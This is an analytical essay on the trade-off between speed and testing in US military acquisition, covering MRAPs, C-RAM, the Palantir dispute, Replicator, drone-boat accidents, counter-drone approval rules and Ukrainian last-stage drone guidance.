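In August 2025 the secretary of defense ordered an overhaul of the system the Joint Staff had used to validate requests. The order, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, was meant to identify and meet the joint force's top needs faster. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes three more memos, issued on 7 November, on acquisition, requirements and arms sales to allies. Instruction 5000.81 remained in effect after these changes, at least at first. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition*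 (2025), issued that December, reproduces it with the service's own additions.

The U.S. Air Force then replaced its own urgent-needs process. In July 2026 its *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) introduced a trial of the "immediate/imminent combat operational need". A need qualifies only if forces are in combat, under attack, facing a natural disaster, or close to deployment or a threat, and if failure to act would mean certain death or unacceptable risk to a primary objective. Simple solutions should arrive within six months and more complicated ones within twelve, with full capability in eighteen. The purchase can serve only the theatre that asked for it.

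The same memo allows weaker testing. It normally requires technology readiness level 7, meaning a prototype has worked in an operational environment. The commander of air operations in the theatre may lower the operational test requirement to level 6, a demonstration in conditions that only resemble the real ones. This lets someone who badly wants the equipment influence how much evidence is required. The memo cannot override the statute, so purchases under the statute still need an operational assessment, but the memo does not mention this.

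The independent test office lost contractors as well as staff. In May 2025 the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered an end to the office's contractor support within seven days. The office could request contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

### Armoured trucks built and tested at the same time

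Mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) are tall armoured trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. Sullivan, a director at GAO, told Congress in *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (2009) that, as of July 2008, improvised bombs accounted for about three-quarters of casualties in combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Marine commanders filed an urgent request for armoured vehicles in February 2005, and the Marine Corps answered it with better-armoured Humvees. Commanders kept asking for something stronger, and in November 2006 the Marine Corps ordered its first 144 mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs). MRAPs reached initial operational capability in October 2007, 33 months after the request. The first 21 months passed before anyone signed a contract, and testing of the competing designs began only in March 2007, so testing cannot explain most of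 the delay.

From then on the Pentagon built, tested and fielded the trucks at the same time. It gave contracts to nine companies and ordered four vehicles from each for blast and driving tests. One company could not deliver its vehicles in time and another's did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. The other designs went through three increasingly demanding rounds of tests, the last of which included 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle. The Marine Corps ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended.

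The testers rated all six variants survivable but effective only with limitations, including size, weight and mobility. Some needed design changes and repairs after production. Soldiers found the trucks poorly suited to narrow city streets and off-road driving, and the Pentagon began buying an all-terrain version for Afghanistan.

Sullivan called the program successful. He thought other programs could copy its simple requirements and proven technology, but not its status as the Pentagon's top priority or its nearly unlimited funding. Buying the vehicles cost about $22.7 billion. The current instruction caps urgent purchases at about $3.1 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars, so a program that large would no longer qualify.

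### How many lives the trucks saved

Casualties among troops in MRAPs were about 75% lower than in Humvees, according to Hicks and Sherman's *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), which cites a book by former defense secretary Ash Carter. Hicks, a former deputy defense secretary, led Replicator, which the article defends. The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP)* (2009) quotes similar figures from Pentagon officials, who put the casualty rate at 6% for MRAPs and 22% for up-armoured Humvees, making the MRAP rate 73% lower.

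The program office's claim that MRAPs saved 40,000 lives, reported in Tadjdeh's *The MRAP*, is harder to believe. In data that two economists later analysed, Army units in the main theatre lost an average of 34 soldiers a month over nearly six years, or about 2,400 in all. If the claim were true, MRAPs would have prevented more than sixteen times as many deaths as the Army suffered there.

The economists Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan (not the GAO director) doubted that MRAPs did much better than cheaper armour. Their 2011 paper, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, compared monthly deaths in 424 Army units as they changed vehicles. It controlled for differences between units and for changes in the fighting in each province. The public version disguises the vehicles as Types 1, 2 and 3. Replacing light vehicles with medium ones reduced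 deaths in infantry units, at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved. Replacing medium vehicles, which cost $170,000 each, with heavy ones, which cost $600,000, made no appreciable difference.

An essay in *Foreign Affairs* identified the vehicles as MRAPs and concluded that they did not greatly reduce deaths beyond what factory-armoured Humvees had achieved (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2012). Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* reports that the same researchers calculated that every seven medium vehicles saved one life in infantry units.

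The Pentagon compared casualty rates between vehicles, while the economists counted all the deaths in a unit. If crews in safer trucks take more dangerous roads, or if the trucks replace tracked vehicles that were even safer, the rate per vehicle can fall while the unit loses as many people as before. The economists found some evidence of the second effect in armoured and cavalry units. The Pentagon's comparison also doesn't show whether MRAPs and Humvees faced the same bombs on the same missions.

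The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research institute, objected that the economists had judged the trucks by deaths and ignored the wounded. That is a fair criticism of their headline figures, which are costs per life saved, but the paper also measured injuries. Rohlfs and Sullivan wrote in reply to another critic that they had measured total unit casualties and that their estimates changed little across many model specifications.

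Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In Rohlfs and Sullivan's data, casualties peaked in month 38, and the heavy vehicles began to arrive in month 42. The economists found "very suggestive evidence" that these vehicles would have been worth their cost in a period of heavier fighting. Their study is therefore weak evidence against buying MRAPs quickly. It may even show how much benefit was lost in the 21 months before the first contract.

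### Automated guns against rockets and mortars

MRAPs involved no AI. The counter-rocket, artillery and mortar (C-RAM) guns that the Army sent to Iraq came closer to AI, because software had to find and track each incoming shell in the few seconds before it landed. Commanders asked for a defense against rockets and mortars in 2004, when insurgents were shelling bases around Baghdad, and the first guns arrived in 2005.

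The Army saved time by adapting the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the Navy already used to protect ships from missiles, for use in Baghdad. Years of service at sea were evidence that the gun worked, but that evidence came from firing over water, not over a city where friendly helicopters crossed the line of fire and people lived under it.

The Army therefore gave the land version explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they miss. Operators watched the airspace and could hold fire. These measures reduced the danger but did not remove it. The gun can fire 75 rounds a second, so at a hypothetical failure rate of one fuse in a hundred, a four-second burst would drop three live rounds on the city.

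Like the hypothetical barracks turret, C-RAM would be exempt from senior review under today's Directive 3000.09. The case for rushing it was strong because the gun was mature, its targets were shells and its failures were likely to be noticed. The Army has published little about its trials of the land version before 2005, so it is hard to judge how much testing the Army skipped in the rush. Counts of interceptions also do not show how many lives the guns saved, because many shells would have landed on empty ground.

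### The dispute over Palantir in Afghanistan

In the third case, critics blamed the reviewers themselves for the danger. Army analysts in Afghanistan stored and searched intelligence with the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A), which many found slow and hard to use. Some units wanted software from Palantir, which later supplied the Maven targeting system, because it made linking people, places and past bomb attacks easier.

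In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, then the senior US intelligence officer in Afghanistan, filed an urgent request for better analysis software and warned that the lack of it was costing lives. Several units asked for Palantir by name. Army officials turned down or delayed some of the requests and promoted DCGS-A, a system the Army had spent years and billions of dollars developing.

In April 2012 the Army Test and Evaluation Command circulated a report that drew on the views of soldiers who used Palantir's software. The report was favourable and recommended more of the company's servers in Afghanistan. The following month the command issued a new version without that recommendation and told recipients to destroy the old one. Representative Duncan Hunter, a California Republican and Marine veteran, accused the Army of keeping a lifesaving tool from troops to protect its own program.

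A test office can have good reason to withdraw a recommendation. Soldiers' praise is evidence that a tool is usable, but not that the links it draws between people are correct or that patrols using it find more bombs. Nobody had run a controlled comparison of the two systems in combat. But the order to destroy the first version made the correction look like suppression. A note explaining the change would have served a legitimate purpose just as well.

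The Army's own system, DCGS-A, also did badly in operational tests in 2012, which found it unreliable and vulnerable to cyberattack. Commanders were using this system while they waited for Palantir. This weakens the argument that the Army was protecting them from untested software, and most of the known dispute was in any case about cost, compatibility and duplication. Palantir sued, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the Army had broken the law by failing to consider properly whether a commercial product could meet its needs. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018, and in 2019 the Army chose Palantir to supply part of a replacement for DCGS-A.

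The court ruled on how the Army buys software, not on whether Palantir's analysis was accurate. A wrong link in such an analysis can send a patrol down a mined road or soldiers to the wrong house, and neither verdict in the dispute shows how often that happened.

### Whether the postponed tests took place

Sullivan reported that the main developmental and operational tests of MRAPs ran until June 2008 and covered all six variants. Later versions were also to be fielded before testing was complete. The Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected All Terrain Vehicle (MRAP-ATV)* describes a plan to drive the all-terrain version 2,000 miles before fielding and another 24,000 in later developmental tests, so troops would receive it after about 8% of the planned miles. The Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Family of Vehicles* reports that evaluations of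 two ambulance variants were complete and that another, of a Cougar truck with new suspension, was scheduled for December 2009.

MRAPs are a poor guide to smaller purchases because the defense secretary, Congress and the test office were watching them. In a 2011 audit, GAO found at least 31 bodies with a role in urgent purchases and at least $76.9 billion in funding over six years. The Pentagon could not identify all of its urgent efforts or their full cost. Without a complete list, nobody could calculate what share of the equipment received its postponed tests.

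The current rules would not fully close that gap, because they require an assessment after fielding but let users' feedback replace a trial. A program could comply by collecting comments from soldiers who like the equipment, which is roughly the kind of evidence that started the Palantir dispute.

### The cost of waiting, as a calculation

The strongest argument for speed is that testing can kill people too, by keeping a useful system from those who need it. Fielding early saves more lives than it costs if

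L × m > p × H

where L is the number of lives the system saves each month, m is the number of months that testing would take, p is the added chance of a serious fault if the force skips the tests, and H is the number of people that fault would kill.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new device saves four lives a month and that full testing takes six months. Waiting for the tests would mean 24 more deaths. Skipping them raises the chance of a serious fault by 20 percentage points, and the fault would kill 40 people before units withdrew the device. That adds 0.2 × 40, or eight, expected deaths, so fielding the device early is better by 16 lives. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse this result.

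| Assumption | Illustrative value | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per month | 4 | below 1.3 |
| Months of testing | 6 | below 2 |
| Added chance of a serious fault | 20 points | above 60 points |
| Deaths caused by the fault | 40 | above 120 |

The economists and the Pentagon disagreed about the first row, lives saved per month. That number has to be measured against the equipment troops already have. If an MRAP protects a crew no better than an armoured Humvee, the number is close to zero, and even a small risk of a serious fault is too much.

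Partial testing is also usually an option. Suppose that one month of tests reduces the added chance of a fault from 20 percentage points to 8. The force loses four lives by waiting and an average of 3.2 to the remaining risk, for a total of 7.2, slightly fewer than the eight it would lose by fielding the device immediately. If a second month reduces the added chance only to 5 points, the total rises to ten. The best plan in this example is to test for a month and then field the device while testing continues, much as the Pentagon did with MRAPs.

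### Why the sum is harder for AI

Hicks and Sherman point out that the MRAP truck was a ready-made solution that did not integrate emerging technology. Engineers could estimate its added chance of failure from long experience with armour and axles. For a new AI system, that estimate often comes mainly from the tests, so a commander who skips them has to guess whether the added chance of failure is low enough to justify doing so.

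A fault may also kill people whom the commander does not count. An MRAP that rolls over injures the soldiers inside, who report it. But when targeting software mistakes farmers for fighters, it kills people outside the force, and the unit may record the strike as a success. Suppose the fault in the example kills 100 civilians as well as the 40 soldiers. The expected deaths from rushing rise from eight to 28, more than the 24 from waiting. A commander who counts only soldiers would still expect eight deaths from rushing, and would choose to rush.

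The law of war forbids attacks that are not directed at military targets, however many soldiers' lives they might save.

Copies of the same AI model also tend to fail together. If each of 500 drones had an independent 20% chance of a defect, about 100 would be defective and the rest would work. If all 500 run the same software, and that software has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault, then either all of them have the fault or none do. The expected number of faulty drones is 100 in both cases, but in the second the whole fleet could become unreliable at once, possibly because an enemy has learned what fools the software.

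More copies also save more lives, so a large fleet is not in itself a reason to wait. Much depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. A fault that kills ten people a month across the fleet will have killed 20 after two months and 120 after a year, at which point the answer in the example reverses. Engineers can sometimes correct every copy with one update, an advantage over trucks, which mechanics have to repair one by one. But engineers can make that correction only after someone has recognised the deaths as errors.

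## Replicator and the autonomous weapons programs that followed

Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could justify a shortcut by pointing to their casualties. In August 2023 the Pentagon sought similar speed in peacetime, in response to China's military build-up. Its Replicator initiative aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous aircraft, boats and other uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander could accept losing them.

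### How Replicator worked

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator's goal before anyone had chosen the systems. In their history of the initiative, Hicks and Sherman explain that they kept the plan quiet until the announcement so that nobody in the department could delay or weaken it. The military services ran the purchases, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, coordinated them. Replicator had no office of its own. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired a steering group that met every quarter to settle issues that lower-level staff could not.

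The initiative cost about $1 billion over two years. Senate appropriators had warned in July 2023 against letting the Pentagon start new programs outside the normal budget cycle, so Hicks's team used existing budget lines and transfers that Congress approved. The team also worked within existing legal powers, so Directive 3000.09 and the laws on testing applied to Replicator as they did to any other purchase.

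The Pentagon normally takes one to two years to choose what to buy. Commands describe what they need, other offices confirm the need, and the services nominate equipment to meet it. Replicator's teams completed these steps between late September and December 2023, when Hicks approved the first group of systems. Troops received the first deliveries in May 2024. A second group followed that summer, with more emphasis on software that lets different kinds of drones communicate and work together.

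Much of this remained secret. The published sum for 2024, "more than $200,000,000", was approximate and below the true figure. Congress and the Pentagon agreed to publish no more than that because naming the budget lines would have shown which kinds of system they were funding. An outsider therefore cannot trace the money to a particular drone and then look for its test record.

### Parallel approvals and concurrency

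In an August 2024 speech, Hicks attributed the speed to running processes in parallel that usually happen one after another. "Now don't mistake this for concurrency", she added, using the Pentagon's word for producing a weapon while engineers are still designing or testing it. She compared concurrency to building fighter jets before the design is done.

Her example was a routine check that a system meets an approved military need. A combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military department would normally verify this in turn and pass along a memo. For Replicator, they joined one secure call instead. If each office had kept the memo for three weeks, the call would have saved about nine weeks without losing any evidence, because the offices were answering the same question from the same information. But an official who would have objected in writing after a week's thought may stay quiet on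 a call with the deputy secretary.

Parallel work becomes riskier when one step depends on the result of another, as a production line depends on a finished design. The expected cost of starting production early is

q × N × c

where q is the chance that testing finds a fault, N is the number of units built by then and c is the cost of fixing each one. Suppose a yard builds 30 drone boats a month during a six-month test, and there is a 20% chance that the test reveals a fault costing $50,000 a boat to repair. The yard will have built 180 boats, so the expected repair bill is 0.2 × 180 × $50,000, or $1.8 million. If each boat costs $1 million, the Pentagon is paying 1% extra to have the fleet six months sooner.

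That trade-off may be worthwhile, but only if the boats stay out of operations until the test is over. If units use them before then, the fault can also kill people, and the formula no longer accounts for the main risk.

Hicks's distinction fits the selection of systems well but the technology less well. The steps that she and Sherman describe running in parallel in late 2023 were mostly administrative: matching equipment to needs, estimating production capacity, and finding contracts and money. Selection went fastest for the most mature systems, but Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that others needed further hardware or software development. When planning the initiative, the team asked whether industry could supply enough systems that were ready or "ready-enough". Hicks and Sherman also present the armoured trucks of the Iraq war as a success to learn from, although the Pentagon built, tested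 and fielded those trucks at the same time.

The deadline also created a risk that delays would shorten testing, which is usually the last stage of the work. Suppose a 24-month plan allows 18 months for choosing and building a drone and six for operational tests. If building takes three months longer than expected, the program has to miss its deadline or cut testing to three months.

### The promise to accelerate review

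Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director, explained in February 2024 how Replicator would handle the directive's senior review (DefenseScoop, *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’*). She said commanders' plans might assume more autonomy than a drone had, and engineers would then have to add the missing autonomy. If that brought the drone under the directive, her team would work with the Pentagon's policy office to "accelerate that review process" and make sure the team was building the right checks.

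A review can be faster without being weaker. The directive sets no minimum length for a review, so officials could save months by reading Replicator files first or by following the tests as they happened. The review would be weaker if officials accepted fewer trials than they would normally expect, or accepted a test plan when they should have had results.

Some of what is known suggests better scheduling. DIU consulted the policy office early. Kumar also said that her team was using already scheduled military exercises to test the systems individually and together, which would give reviewers more evidence. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision of the directive and knew the rules well, advised Hicks's team on whether the goal was technically feasible.

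Kumar's account is less reassuring about timing. The directive requires the first approval before formal development, but she described bringing in the reviewers "as we build". This would comply if the engineers were still making prototypes, but if formal development had begun, the first review would already be late, however quickly officials completed it. The public record doesn't show which was the case for any Replicator system.

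Describing the culture she wanted, Kumar said Replicator had relieved "a lot of our fear of getting in trouble" and that some capabilities would "just not work". This tolerance of failure is healthy in a trial, where failures do little harm and teach something. It is less suited to an approval decision, because a mistaken approval can put a faulty weapon into use.

Replicator's two leaders also had unusual power over the review. Grady, as vice chairman, was one of the approving officials and could request the urgent-need waiver, which Hicks, as deputy secretary, could grant. Together they could have waived the requirement without the other reviewers' agreement, though there is no evidence that they did. The duty to notify Congress of each waiver began only in December 2025, after Replicator's two years had ended.

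No Replicator system is publicly known to have gone through senior review or received a waiver. Bajak (2023) reports in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Hicks and Sherman describe the budget negotiations in detail but do not discuss the directive.

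Many of the systems may not have needed the review, because a drone whose pilot chooses every target is exempt. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that drone autonomy still requires significant involvement by pilots. The second approval is also due only before a drone is used in operations, not on delivery, and a unit can train with a new drone for a year before that use. The Pentagon was also deliberately hiding details from China, so its silence is poor evidence of whether it carried out reviews.

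### How many systems arrived

The two years ended in late August 2025. A former DIU official said that "hundreds" of systems had reached troops by the time the official left that June, and that thousands more were on contract. If the target of "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, manufacturers would have had to deliver more than 1,000 systems in the last two or three months to meet it, after delivering fewer than that in the previous year. Replicator therefore probably missed its target, but the Pentagon has published no count that would confirm this.

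Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left the Pentagon in January 2025, and that they cannot say whether it met its goal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that it had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands, which is consistent with the goal not having been met. In December 2025, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were conducting live exercises with it.

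If the deadline did slip, that is mild evidence that officials did not cut everything else to meet it, though they may still have shortened the tests.

### The drone-boat accidents

The best public evidence about testing in this period comes from two accidents off California in the summer of 2025. Jeans reported for Reuters that August that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy trial in July. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats.

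A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, another BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention. Someone had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

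A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. Reuters did not establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident or that the boats were bought through Replicator, although DIU and the Navy were both central to the initiative.

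There is a good case that the tests worked as intended. Faults between one company's boat and another company's software may appear only when the two run together, and a trial is the right place to discover them. Nobody was seriously hurt, and officials paused a contract afterward. If the boats had first worked together in the Taiwan Strait, the stall might have made a mission fail.

But cheaper tests could perhaps have found some of these faults earlier. Before launch, engineers can connect a boat's control system to the outside software on a bench and watch for lost messages. They can also ask whether an engine should obey a throttle command while the boat is under tow. The Navy has not published the test plan, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers never did these checks, or did them and missed faults that the sea trial, the next safeguard, then caught.

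Two accidents also do not establish a failure rate, because the number of trial runs is not public. Two in 20 runs would be alarming, but two in 2,000 might be normal for new technology.

The Navy was buying BlackSea's boats in quantity while it was still finding basic problems in how they worked with autonomy software. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 by August 2025, according to The Maritime Executive, and Reuters put its output at dozens a month. This is close to the concurrency that Hicks had disclaimed, although the hulls were mature and crews can also drive the boats by remote control. The trials were a sensible safeguard, but by then the Navy had many boats to correct. If the remaining faults are in the software, an update may fix every boat cheaply.

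The towing accident in June 2025 also weakens a common argument for accepting more risk with uncrewed systems, which is that nobody is on board. The person in danger was on the boat next to the drone. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, had made the argument in February 2024. He also wanted such systems to be controllable, reliable and under human oversight when lives were at stake.

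### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

When Replicator's two years ended, its work on expendable drones passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal, which Hicks and Sherman cite for the transfer, reported that delays were one reason for it.

The group has no publicly known testing or approval rules of its own. Its work is still subject to Directive 3000.09, which applies to Special Operations Command as well as the services. But the move made the work harder to follow. Hicks had set a public target and date that outsiders could use to judge Replicator, and the group has not published an equivalent.

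In mid-2026 Hegseth added another layer of management over drone purchases by ordering the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A single manager could keep two services from duplicating a test, but could also decide that one test is enough when two would have given different results. For example, a drone that works for the Army in a desert may fail for the Navy in salt spray.

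### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

In September 2024, then-Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin launched Replicator's second phase to protect important bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. In August 2025 Hegseth moved the second phase's resources into a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, and argued that the Pentagon "must focus on speed over process", according to TWZ's *New Pentagon Task Force Aims To Accelerate Drone Defense*. The task force replaced an older joint office that did the same work.

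The task force's founding order also required the department's technology leaders to recommend a dedicated counter-drone test and training range within 30 days, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Defense memo orders JIATF 401 under Army leadership*. Programs often wait for a place to fire weapons at real targets, and another range would shorten the wait without reducing the number of trials.

The larger changes came a year later, in a memo dated 28 September 2026 that the Pentagon released on 2 October. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary credited to the department, gives the details. How much evidence is lost under each rule depends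 on how officials apply it.

| Rule | How it saves time | How it could cost evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The services do not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. | A second service relies on the first one's review. | Officials treat a new site or software version as the same when it is not. |
| Lawyers generally finish a required review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. | The file spends less time in a queue. | Someone declares the information complete before the test results are in. |
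| Officials use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where testing supports a low or manageable risk. | Units start using the equipment before every question is closed. | Officials keep renewing the interim approval and nobody finishes the work. |
| Tested software gets permission to run on military networks in days or weeks instead of months. | One process replaces several. | Reviewers drop a check that was not a duplicate. |
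| If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. | Forgotten requests resurface. | Reviewers approve a doubtful system to avoid the complaint. |

The rule against repeated safety reviews is the easiest to defend. If the Army has established that a gun's ammunition is safe to store and handle, the Navy gains little by establishing it again. But sharing reviews works only if "use" is defined narrowly, because a jammer that is harmless at a desert outpost could disrupt radios at a base beside a civilian airport.

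Ten days is short for a legal review, but the period starts only when the lawyers have the information they need. The published summary does not specify who decides when that information is complete. The rule will protect the quality of the review if lawyers can stop the ten-day period when, for example, error rates are missing. If commanders or program managers decide instead, lawyers may have to give an opinion based on too little data. The summary does state that the memo does not authorise violations of law or compromises to the safety of the public or troops.

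The corrected guidance Hegseth issued on 5 November instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The rule is sound because it makes mistaken delays visible. A reviewer who approves a dangerous weapon may face an inquiry, while one who delays a useful weapon for six months has usually faced no consequences, even if a drone killed soldiers in the meantime.

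The rule could also overcorrect by giving unsure reviewers one more reason to approve. A refusal now needs a written reason and goes to a body whose purpose is to get counter-drone equipment into use, while the published accounts describe no matching report on approvals that turn out badly. The strength of this effect will depend on whether the task force treats a well-argued refusal as useful information or as an obstacle.

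The correction also removed a sentence under which a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews would instead go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. A footnote described the change as removing references to the deputy's post, so the most likely explanation is administrative. But by Vincent's account, the correction removed the whole sentence about the fielding review, not just the lawyer's title, and Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the change.

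The memo speeds up the checks but, as published, gives nobody the power to waive tests outright. The Barrier Removal Board, which the Pentagon created earlier in 2026, has that power. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) announced a study of how far the services had followed the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The study may provide better evidence of how the services apply such rules. It began in April, before the new memo, so it could provide a baseline.

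Safety is a particular concern because many of these weapons will operate over the United States. In November 2026 five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before it is deployed (Singsit, 2026, *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*). The agreement followed a surge in unauthorised drone flights over sensitive American sites (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

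### Why most counter-drone weapons need no waiver

Counter-drone weapons attack equipment, usually close to the people they protect, and Directive 3000.09 exempts many of these weapons from senior review. The hypothetical examples below apply the exemptions in the directive's 2023 text.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gun that fires only at a drone its operator has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous. |
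| A jammer that automatically cuts the radio link of any drone near a base | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. |
| A gun at a staffed base that picks targets from an incoming swarm while an operator watches and can stop it | No | It defends people against a massed attack, under supervision. |
| The same gun, set to shoot down a single slow camera drone by itself | Probably yes | It uses kinetic force, and the intruder is neither very fast nor part of a massed attack. |
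| Interceptors that hunt drones ten kilometres away without radio contact | Yes | Nobody can step in to stop an attack. |
| A system that also fires at the people launching the drones | Yes, if it selects them itself | The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment. |

The camera drone is a realistic problem because some flights over American bases have raised fears of surveillance rather than attack. A base could avoid the review by having an operator choose the target, which is practical when there is one slow drone and plenty of time. Autonomy is most useful against a swarm, which is also the case where the exemption is most likely to apply.

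An exempt weapon doesn't need the urgent-need waiver, so Congress receives no waiver notice. Autonomous counter-drone weapons could therefore spread rapidly without any waivers on record.

The case for this exemption is reasonable. A supervised gun that shoots at incoming drones is less likely to kill the wrong person than a drone that searches a road for targets, and crews under attack have only seconds. But the exemption makes the other checks more important, because three senior officials no longer have to ask whether the tests were realistic. The review of a counter-drone gun then depends mainly on the service's own testers, safety reviewers and lawyers, and the October memo requires the safety reviewers and lawyers to work faster.

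### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's most ambitious step was the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced in September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is meant to combine buying weapons with using them. Until it exists, a team called Project Agincourt is testing the approach. Owen West, who took leave as director of DIU to lead the team, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, report directly to Hegseth.

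Their public letter of October 2026 explains how they want their work to be judged. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes their principle that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". It also reports that they will measure success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a scalable, fielded solution, rather than by paperwork milestones.

That measure rewards speed more reliably than precision. A program that drops a four-month test immediately improves its score by four months, while a fault the test would have found may appear a year later, in another unit's accident report. West and Strasiser could correct for this by counting a solution only after it has worked for some months, or by publishing failures alongside delivery times. Their insistence on precision suggests they see the danger, but they have not announced any such change.

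Hegseth's announcement did not change any test or approval rule. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, gives the project until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's proposed purchasing and service-like powers, and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. Those talks are the natural time to decide who will test the command's weapons. A command that buys drones and fights with them would need testers who are as separate from its buyers as testers in the existing services are. It could perhaps borrow them from the Army or Navy.

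The plan to link front-line units with engineers in fast cycles of adaptation will also test the rules on modified weapons. A later version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if it is substantially different. Suppose the command updates a drone's targeting software every two weeks. Most of the 26 updates in a year would be too small to require another review, but the small updates could add up to a substantially different weapon. To catch this, someone has to compare each new version with the one officials last approved, as well as with the previous version.

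Replicator's organisers could save time by putting three offices on one call, but when software changes every two weeks, collecting new evidence is more likely to cause the delay. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, recommends investing in test environments and in red-teaming, where testers play the enemy and try to make a system fail. He warns that severely cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage troops from adopting AI at all, because how widely they use it will depend on how much they trust it.

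## How Ukraine approves AI-guided drones during the war

Ukraine already works at the pace that planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command want to reach, with engineers changing drones for units in combat. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the government has rewritten its approval rules several times and published enough about them for an outsider to follow a drone from the workshop to the front. Suppose a small company builds a guidance module, a circuit board whose software processes images from a drone's camera, and sells it on a quadcopter that carries two kilograms of explosive.

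### What last-stage guidance does

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by live video. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands. Defenders tend to put jammers near what they want to protect, so the link often fails as the drone nears its target. Last-stage guidance, also known as last-mile targeting, steers the drone the rest of the way after the link fails.

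1. The pilot flies towards the enemy and finds a target on the screen.
2. The pilot marks the target while the video still works.
3. The software finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone keeps going and hits the marked object.

The simplest guidance modules follow a patch of pixels and can lose it when a vehicle drives into shadow. Newer ones use a neural network to recognise the object, even as it passes a line of trees, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. One Ukrainian company, the Fourth Law, sells such a module for about $70.

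Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a drone like this would count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from senior review. But the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link drops. If the software loses track of a truck behind a barn and locks onto a different truck on the other side, nobody can correct it.

The military benefit could be very large. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the Fourth Law's founder, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with the company's products. The figure is preliminary and comes from the seller. If it is accurate, a brigade launching 1,000 drones a month would hit 800 targets instead of 200.

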